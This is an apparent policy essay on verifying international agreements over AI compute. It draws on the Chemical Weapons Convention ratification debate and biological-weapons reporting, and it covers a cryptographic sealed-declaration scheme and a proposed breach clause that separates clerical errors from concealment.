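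The Supermicro case has a similar delay. According to Epoch, the US Commerce Department put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment made the allegations public. So the government could stop exports based on what it knew, without having to prove it to anyone. The indictment also shows that a government may suspect much more than it can prove. Prosecutors alleged a $2.5 billion scheme, and Epoch thinks they believed at least half of the hardware reached China, but they explicitly said so only for servers worth $510 million.

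The delay affects the payoff model for a declaration because cheaters are deterred by the chance of exposure, which may be far below the chance of detection. If American intelligence would find a hidden site 40% of the time but would be willing to reveal it in only a third of those cases, the chance of exposure is about 13%, which is below the break-even point of one in six (about 17%). Some penalties, such as a quiet cutoff of chip sales, do not require public proof. But it is hard to suspend a treaty or persuade allies to join in sanctions with evidence that nobody else may examine.

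The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommends that American intelligence agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. That should give the United States more information, but it would help much less in proving its findings to other governments, which have reason to ask for more than assurances after the false claims about Iraq.

Commercial satellites are useful because they don't have to be kept secret. If an agency learns of a hidden site from an informant, it can buy a satellite photograph of the site and publish that instead of the informant's report. This works only when the photograph shows something incriminating. A picture of a plain building would persuade no one, and the other side could infer from it that the accusation must have come from a person.

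An agency can also ask inspectors to visit an address without explaining how it learned of the site, and what they find there is evidence that doesn't depend on the agency's source. The declaration makes the request simple, because inspectors only have to check whether the building contains AI chips and whether its address is on the list. If the state refuses the inspection, as North Korea did in 1993, the other parties may be able to treat the refusal as a violation without knowing what is inside.

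## Reporting records: the burden on honest parties and the wording that limits it

Even a state that intends to comply with a treaty has reasons not to give inspectors a list of its sites. American senators argued over those reasons in April 1997, when they debated whether to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention requires members to declare any chemical weapons they have, as well as civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. Leading senators on both sides accepted that a member could leave something out of its declaration and that inspectors might never notice.

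### The case against hollow declarations

Jon Kyl, a Republican from Arizona, made the fullest case against the Chemical Weapons Convention in a statement printed in the Congressional Record (1997). "History shows that hollow declarations are worse than none at all", he argued. He said that countries that had never wanted chemical weapons would obey the treaty, and that the others would ignore it whether or not they had signed.

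Kyl had good evidence that violations would be hard to find. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1993 that a determined government could defeat inspections of undeclared sites by using the delays the convention allowed. William Webster, who had run both the FBI and the CIA, testified that a factory could remove every trace of chemical weapons production in under nine hours.

Kyl thought punishment was even less likely than detection. Iraq had gassed Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s, and diplomats who met afterward could not agree on sanctions, or even on naming Iraq in their statement. If governments would not punish a country for using chemical weapons, he asked, why would they punish one for merely having them, on weaker evidence? Under Article XII of the convention, a violator risked little more than its privileges as a member.

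The treaty would also burden honest countries from the start. Kyl contacted 25 companies in Arizona that might have to file reports. One in Phoenix expected to spend $70,000 a year on them, and told him it could not trace its chemicals back to 1946, as the treaty required, because the records no longer existed. A construction company in Tucson thought it would need a chemist before it could state without reservation that it had none of the listed substances. Foreign inspectors might also learn a secret manufacturing process from a pressure gauge or the residue in a valve. In exchange, Kyl said, the United States would get "no assurance at all" that it could deter somebody from making poison gas on the other side of the world. Richard Kerr, a former deputy director of the CIA, expected the treaty to reveal most about the countries "that are least likely to develop and use these weapons".

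Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, told the Senate that the treaty was worse than nothing because it would give Americans a false sense of security (Congressional Record, April 23, 1997). Kyl pointed out that the budget for defense against chemical and biological weapons had already fallen from $792 million in 1992 to a requested $619 million for 1998. The drop is weak evidence, since military budgets generally fell after the Cold War.

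Most of this applies to AI chips with very few changes, including the risk that a government with its rivals' lists would put less effort into monitoring those rivals.

Four years later, the American government used a similar argument to reject another agreement. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and negotiators in Geneva had spent more than six years on a protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and factories and accept some visits. On July 25, 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the draft and that no amendment would fix it. He argued that it would not make compliance any easier to verify, would do little to deter countries that wanted the weapons, and would "put national security and confidential business information at risk".

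The talks ended without a protocol. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) attributes this to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls. It adds that the technology made those disputes harder to settle, because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Data centers pose the same problem, since their chips can serve a hospital or train a forbidden model.

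### What the supporters answered

In 1997, Joe Biden led the case for ratifying the Chemical Weapons Convention. He pointed out that American intelligence agencies would have to look for foreign chemical weapons whether or not the United States joined. Joining would at least give them declarations and inspections to work with, so he argued that every weakness critics complained of would be worse outside the treaty. He also quoted Ronald Lehman, who had directed the US arms control agency under the first President Bush. Lehman did not have high confidence that the United States would detect cheating, "but the cheater must still worry that we might". Warren Christopher, the secretary of state, had made the same argument in a passage quoted in the Congressional Record (1996), saying that parties tempted to cheat "will never be sure they can evade detection and ...".

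This is the payoff model without numbers, but deterrence depends on them. A cheater who thinks the chance of exposure is 2% may worry and still go ahead.

Madeleine Albright, who succeeded Christopher, compared the skeptics to people who would abolish laws because criminals break them. The comparison does not address Kyl's complaint that this particular law had no one to enforce it.

Richard Lugar, a Republican who supported the treaty, had a better reply. He quoted an article by Lehman, the weapons inspector David Kay and the former CIA director James Woolsey, which argued that inspections could slow a weapons program, make it more expensive and produce "the usable evidence needed to convince doubting allies". This part of the debate is also in the Congressional Record. Kyl had quoted Woolsey's testimony that the CIA could not be confident of detecting violations. Woolsey evidently thought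 the United States should join the treaty even though it was hard to verify.

Industry was less alarmed than Kyl's letters from Arizona suggest. According to the Congressional Record, the heads of 53 large chemical companies supported ratification, partly because they would lose exports if the United States stayed out. But large companies can afford staff to fill in forms, and Kyl's examples came mostly from smaller ones.

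Biden and Helms also negotiated 28 conditions on American membership, several of which reduced the burden on honest firms. Inspectors would need a search warrant if an owner refused them entry. Samples from American companies could not go to foreign laboratories. If an employee of the inspectorate leaked a company's secrets and caused it a financial loss, the United States would withhold money until the inspectorate waived that person's immunity. Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, had warned the Senate in 1996 against "illusory arms control measures", but he endorsed the treaty once these conditions were in place.

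The Senate approved it on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997).

Kyl warned that countries with something to hide would copy the American protections. This is a real drawback of making a treaty easier on honest members, because a cheater can use a rule that protects a drug company's formula from inspectors to hide anything it claims is such a formula.

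Later events partly supported each side. Syria left weapons off its declaration and eventually lost its vote, much as Kyl would have predicted, but it also gave up every weapon it did declare. In the convention's first quarter-century, no member requested a surprise "challenge" inspection, the kind Kyl expected to expose trade secrets. Kyl was too pessimistic about enforcement in at least one case. He cited the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk as a violation the United States had in effect ignored, but American pressure eventually led the Soviet Union to dismantle it.

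### Paperwork and missing reports

Reporting costs would be trivial for the owners of large AI data centers and significant for small ones. Kyl put the cost of reporting at $50,000 to $150,000 a year for some companies, and American prices have roughly doubled since. If each of the invented state's 40 sites spent $300,000 a year, the total would be $12 million. The state's 1.2 million H100-equivalents would have cost around $37.5 billion at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, so annual reporting would cost about 0.03% as much as the chips. But a university with 17 H100s would also be above the threshold in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. Its chips would have cost about $530,000, and $100,000 of reporting a year would be nearly a fifth of that.

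Many governments do not file even fairly simple reports. Since 1987, members of the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly reports on their high-security laboratories, defensive research and unusual outbreaks of disease. Until about 2020, fewer than half filed in a typical year. The share has since risen to somewhat more than half of the nearly 190 members.

There is little reason to think that most of the others are cheating. They are mostly small countries with few relevant laboratories, and often no official responsible for collecting the information. Filing a report doesn't prove honesty either. The Soviet Union filed reports in the late 1980s while it was still running a secret weapons program.

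Even governments that regard themselves as compliant leave things out of their reports. In September 2001, weeks after Mahley's speech, American journalists revealed secret defensive projects that the United States had not mentioned in its yearly reports. One was a small germ factory that the Pentagon had built in Nevada from commercially available parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. American officials considered the work legal, but another government that discovered it could easily have concluded that it was not.

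The closest precedent for a register of AI compute is a European Union rule on energy reporting. Data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year, and the first reports were due in September 2024. Operators reported on well under half of the data centers the rule covered. Many national governments had not yet written the requirement into their own laws, so the missing reports are more likely due to lateness and confusion than to concealment.

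The European threshold is about 500 H100-equivalents, assuming roughly one kilowatt each, or about 30 times the threshold of 16 in Scher and colleagues' draft. A register under that draft would have to reach many more and much smaller owners within 120 days. The European rule also exempts data centers that exclusively serve defense or civil protection. An AI agreement could hardly do the same, since those are among the sites a rival would most want to know about.

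A low response from small countries would matter less for AI than for biology, because the United States and China have most of the world's AI compute. A low response from companies would matter more, because each government would be signing on behalf of thousands of private owners, some of whom might never have heard of the register.

### What a list gives away

An inspection can be too weak to catch cheats and still let inspectors see too much, so Biden was wrong to accuse his opponents of contradicting themselves when they made both complaints. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that an agreement has to make a state transparent enough for others to trust it, without revealing so much that they could use what they learn to attack or overthrow it. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

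In their model, one state decides whether to arm in secret, and a rival offers it a reward for not doing so. The state complies if the reward it risks losing is worth more than the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a secret program costs 1 a year and has a 10% yearly chance of success, and success would be worth 30. The temptation to cheat is then 10% of 30, minus the cost of 1, which is 2. If the largest reward the rival would be willing to offer is worth 5, the state has to face at least a 40% chance of losing it each year. Success would itself reveal the program, which accounts for 10 points of that 40. For the rest, the rival needs about a one-in-three chance of detecting a program that has not yet succeeded. (These numbers are invented, and the calculation ignores the model's small discount for delay.)

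Suppose the rival can reach that chance of detection only by sending inspectors, who also learn which bases are poorly defended. Attacking becomes easier, so the rival gains less from keeping the peace and will offer a reward of no more than, say, 3. To deter cheating with this smaller reward, it needs a 63% chance of detection. That requires more access, which may reveal more weaknesses.

Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the effort to disarm Iraq, the period between the world wars, and the Cold War. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed how weak its forces were, while France would not accept limits without inspections. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited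 weapons that each could count from a distance.

A declaration without inspections reveals less than one with them, though Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports can also let others infer things the state did not mean to reveal. How much a list of AI data centers would reveal depends on what rivals already know. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. The invented state's sites average 30,000, so a rival with good satellites would learn little from most of the 40 addresses. It would learn more from the chip types, the connections between the chips, and the addresses of small clusters that serve the military. The objection that a register is a list of targets therefore applies mainly to the smallest sites.

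Daley applies the trade-off to AI by imagining an agreement under which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance and have them monitored. To check that a run stayed under the limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. The same information could show how quickly a country could mobilize its compute in a crisis, or how a leading laboratory organizes its most valuable work.

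A single register covers only one point in time, but Scher and colleagues would also require regular updates and transfer notices. A rival could combine a few years of these with satellite images and job advertisements to work out where a country was expanding and what was holding it back. Daley adds that a state has to consider what future AI systems might infer from data it hands over now. He fears a vicious circle in which a state worried about spying reveals less, its rivals become more uncertain, their domestic critics demand stricter verification, and this makes spying easier.

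A dispute over numbers stopped a ban on all nuclear tests in much the same way. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. They settled for a treaty that left out underground tests, which would have needed inspectors. Daley expects future opponents of an AI agreement to present some "killer amendments" as engineering requirements. Biden used almost the same phrase for five conditions that would have kept the United States out of the chemical weapons treaty.

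Daley's remedy, which he calls filterability, is that monitoring equipment should reveal only whether the inspected state is complying. The state should also be able to check what the equipment collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this can work against a government determined to learn more. A simple register is easier to filter than a training run because the parties can decide in advance which columns it has.

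### When a mistake looks like a lie

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a rival may miss cheating but never mistakes an honest state for a cheat. This leaves out a danger to honest states, because real registers contain mistakes. Suppose each site's entry has a 1% chance of containing an error each time a state updates its register. With 40 sites and four updates a year, the invented state would file 160 entries a year and have about an 80% chance of making at least one error. If the breach clause covered any false statement or omission, as paragraph 4 of Resolution 1441 did on one reading, an honest state would probably be in breach within a year.

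A heavy penalty makes this worse. The payoff model sets the penalty for a false declaration at 60, so an honest state with a 5% chance that others will mistake an error for a lie faces an expected loss of 3. It can avoid that loss by declaring nothing. Raising the penalty to 200 to deter more cheaters would also raise the honest state's expected loss to 10, and that state might reasonably refuse to sign.

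Better records can prevent some of these accusations. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a broken or discarded chip would count as a working one until monitors certified its destruction. A state that scrapped 200,000 H100-equivalents would then have certificates to show, which Iraq lacked for the weapons it destroyed in 1991. But the rule could not help with chips discarded before the agreement began. The parties would have to accept weaker evidence for those, such as recyclers' invoices, or agree on an allowance.

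### Totals first, then a sealed list

States could limit what they reveal at first by declaring totals before sites. Scher and colleagues outline a sequence in which the United States and China begin with limited declarations, then confidentially exchange the locations and capacities of their data centers each year, and adopt the full register only later. A total gives a rival no targets, but it is much harder to disprove than a list of sites.

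In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2018), Philippe, Glaser and Felten propose a way for a state to commit to a full list of sites without showing it to anyone. They designed it for North Korea, which would not want to give the United States a map of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes the idea among its cryptographic tools.

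The scheme relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short string of digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the text.

1. It lays a grid over its map. For North Korea, a grid with points about a mile apart has 151,200 of them.
2. It writes an entry for every grid point, either describing the site there or stating that there is none, and adds a long random number to each entry. Without the random number, a rival could hash the words "no site" and see which entries matched.
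3. It hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It then pairs up the results and repeats the process until a single hash is left. North Korea would need 18 rounds.
4. It publishes the final hash, which is short enough to write on a piece of paper.
5. To open one entry later, it reveals the text, the random number and the 18 other hashes needed to repeat the calculation. Anyone can then check that the result matches the published hash. All the other entries stay sealed.

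Suppose the invented state seals the entry "no site" for a grid point where it has a secret data center. A year later, somebody discovers the building, and the state wants to pretend it had declared the site. Changing the entry would change its hash, the hash of the pair, and every hash above that, so the final hash would no longer match the one everyone wrote down a year earlier.

The state could escape only by finding two different texts that have the same hash. For a good 256-bit hash function, that takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts. A computer that made a billion billion attempts a second would need around ten trillion years. The state would also have to find the pair before publishing the hash, because matching a hash it has already published is far harder.

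Hash functions sometimes fail. In 2017, researchers produced two different documents with the same hash under an older standard, SHA-1. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest combining several functions, perhaps one that each side trusts, so that the seal remains secure as long as any one of them does.

The sealed list keeps one of the main advantages of an open one, which is that other parties can check a suspected site against it. If American intelligence suspects a 41st site, the United States can name the grid point and ask the state to open that entry. If the entry lists a site, both sides can wait for a scheduled inspection. If it says "no site", the state has to let inspectors look at once, and a building full of AI chips would prove that the declaration was false on the day it was sealed. The other parties could treat a refusal to open the entry like a refusal to admit inspectors.

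Sealing prevents a state from changing its declaration but doesn't make it true. A state could also enter a site at thousands of empty grid points so that any site discovered later would match an entry. The parties could prevent this by requiring each state to publish its number of sites and total compute alongside the hash. The invented state would announce 40 sites and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and when it opened the sealed entries, they would have to add up to those figures.

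Asking about a particular place also reveals to the state what others suspect. The United States could hide its real question among dozens of others, but the state would have to open every entry the United States asked about, so the parties would need to agree on a limit to the number of questions. North Korea was supposed to freeze its program and stop moving weapons between sites, whereas a country's AI chips change all the time. The invented state would need to publish a new hash with each 90-day update and keep the old entries, so that others could ask what it had declared on an earlier date.

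### What existing clauses leave open

Even a perfectly preserved declaration is of limited use if the parties cannot agree on what happens when it turns out to be wrong. Under the general rule in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a breach is material if a state repudiates the treaty without justification or violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

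| | Article 60 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| When a false declaration counts | When it violates an essential provision | Not defined separately from other violations | Not defined separately from other violations |
| Time to explain | Usually three months' notice before the other side acts | 10 days to answer a request for clarification | 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and 5 days to clarify it |
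| Who decides | The other parties, at first | The member states and their executive council | An executive council that begins with the United States and China |
| Possible consequences | Suspending or ending the treaty | Loss of rights, recommended sanctions, referral to the United Nations | More monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or, in extreme cases, force |

Article 60 works best between two countries, because either can suspend the treaty if the other commits a material breach. In a treaty with many members, the others generally have to agree unanimously to suspend it for everyone, although a state that the breach particularly affects can suspend it toward the violator. The article does not cover small errors. Leaving out a secret cluster of 50,000 chips would surely violate an essential provision of an AI agreement, and miscounting a storeroom would not, but many reporting failures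 would fall between these two cases.

The Chemical Weapons Convention handles intermediate cases better, because its executive council can ask a member to correct a problem by a deadline. In 2020 it gave Syria 90 days. But missing the deadline brings no automatic penalty, which is the weakness Kyl identified.

Scher and colleagues' draft is faster, as it must be if a forbidden training run takes only days. But its executive council decides by consensus, with no exception for an accused member. China or the United States could therefore block a finding against itself or veto a challenge inspection on its own territory.

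At the other extreme, any party with credible evidence that another is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and military strikes. These are meant to be a last resort, and the council would review them, though possibly only afterward. The draft doesn't specify how serious a false register must be to count as such evidence, so a hidden cluster could lead to either a vetoed complaint or an air strike.

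### A clause for the invented declaration

A more precise clause could distinguish clerical errors from concealment before any dispute begins. The following version is an example, and negotiators might choose other numbers.

1. If inspectors count within 3% of the declared compute at a listed site, the state corrects the figure in its next update and has committed no violation.
2. If the difference is larger, or if an unlisted cluster above 16 H100-equivalents comes to light, the state has 90 days to correct the register and explain the error. Inspectors monitor the chips in the meantime.
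3. A review panel of five decides whether the explanation is adequate. The United States and China appoint one member each and choose the other three jointly. Four votes are enough for a decision. An error that the state has not corrected or adequately explained is a violation.
4. A state has concealed a site if it disguised the site, refused to admit inspectors, or denied that the site existed after having 10 days to check. Concealment is a material breach, and a later correction does not cancel it.

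| What comes to light | Result under the clause |
|---|---|
| Site 12 declared 30,000 H100-equivalents, and inspectors count 30,600 | A 2% difference, which the state corrects in its next update |
| Site 17 declared 30,000, and inspectors count 33,000 | A 10% difference. Invoices show that the extra chips arrived after the register's date, so there is no violation |
| A university has 20 unlisted H100s in a laboratory | The state adds them within 90 days and explains the oversight |
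| Sales records suggest that 200,000 H100-equivalents are missing | No finding, because the estimate is too uncertain, but a good reason to ask questions and inspect |
| A converted warehouse holds 12,000 unlisted H100-equivalents, and the government had denied that there were any chips there | Concealment, and so a material breach |

The 3% must apply only to sites on the list, because 3% of the national total is 36,000 H100-equivalents. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, a hidden site of that size could complete a prohibited training run in about eight hours. Inspectors must also do the counting themselves, since satellite estimates are far too rough to show a 3% difference.

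Prohibited runs can be short enough to finish within the 90-day correction period, so the period would be reckless if nobody were monitoring the chips. Monitoring cannot undo a run that the state completed before anyone found the chips, but the panel could treat the resulting model as evidence when it considers the state's explanation.

A limit on the number of corrections would stop a state from amending its list as often as Syria did, but it would also catch too many honest states. With a 1% chance of error per entry, the invented state would have a 62% chance of making three or more errors in two years. The clause is instead based on how the state behaved. An omission counts as an error if an official answers "we missed that one, come and see", but as concealment if the official denies that the building has any chips in it.

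This test will sometimes be unfair, because a company might hide chips from its own government, which would then deny their existence in good faith. The clause could let the panel reduce the finding to an ordinary violation if the government promptly handed over the chips and prosecuted the company. Other states would have to judge whether the prosecution was genuine.

The clause mainly helps an honest state by lowering its risk of the heaviest penalty. If it reduced the chance that an error would count as a material breach from 5% to 0.5%, the state's expected loss in the payoff model would fall from 3 to 0.3. The liar with a hidden site would still face the full penalty of 60 if the other parties were willing to impose it.

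The panel would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. Neither the United States nor China has much experience of letting a five-member panel decide whether it has broken a security treaty, and both may insist on a veto. Either could also ignore a finding against it. But a cheater that needs foreign chips or chipmaking machines depends on suppliers such as Taiwan and the Netherlands. Their governments would have a much better reason to stop sales if four of the five panel members had found concealment than if only the cheater's rival had alleged it.
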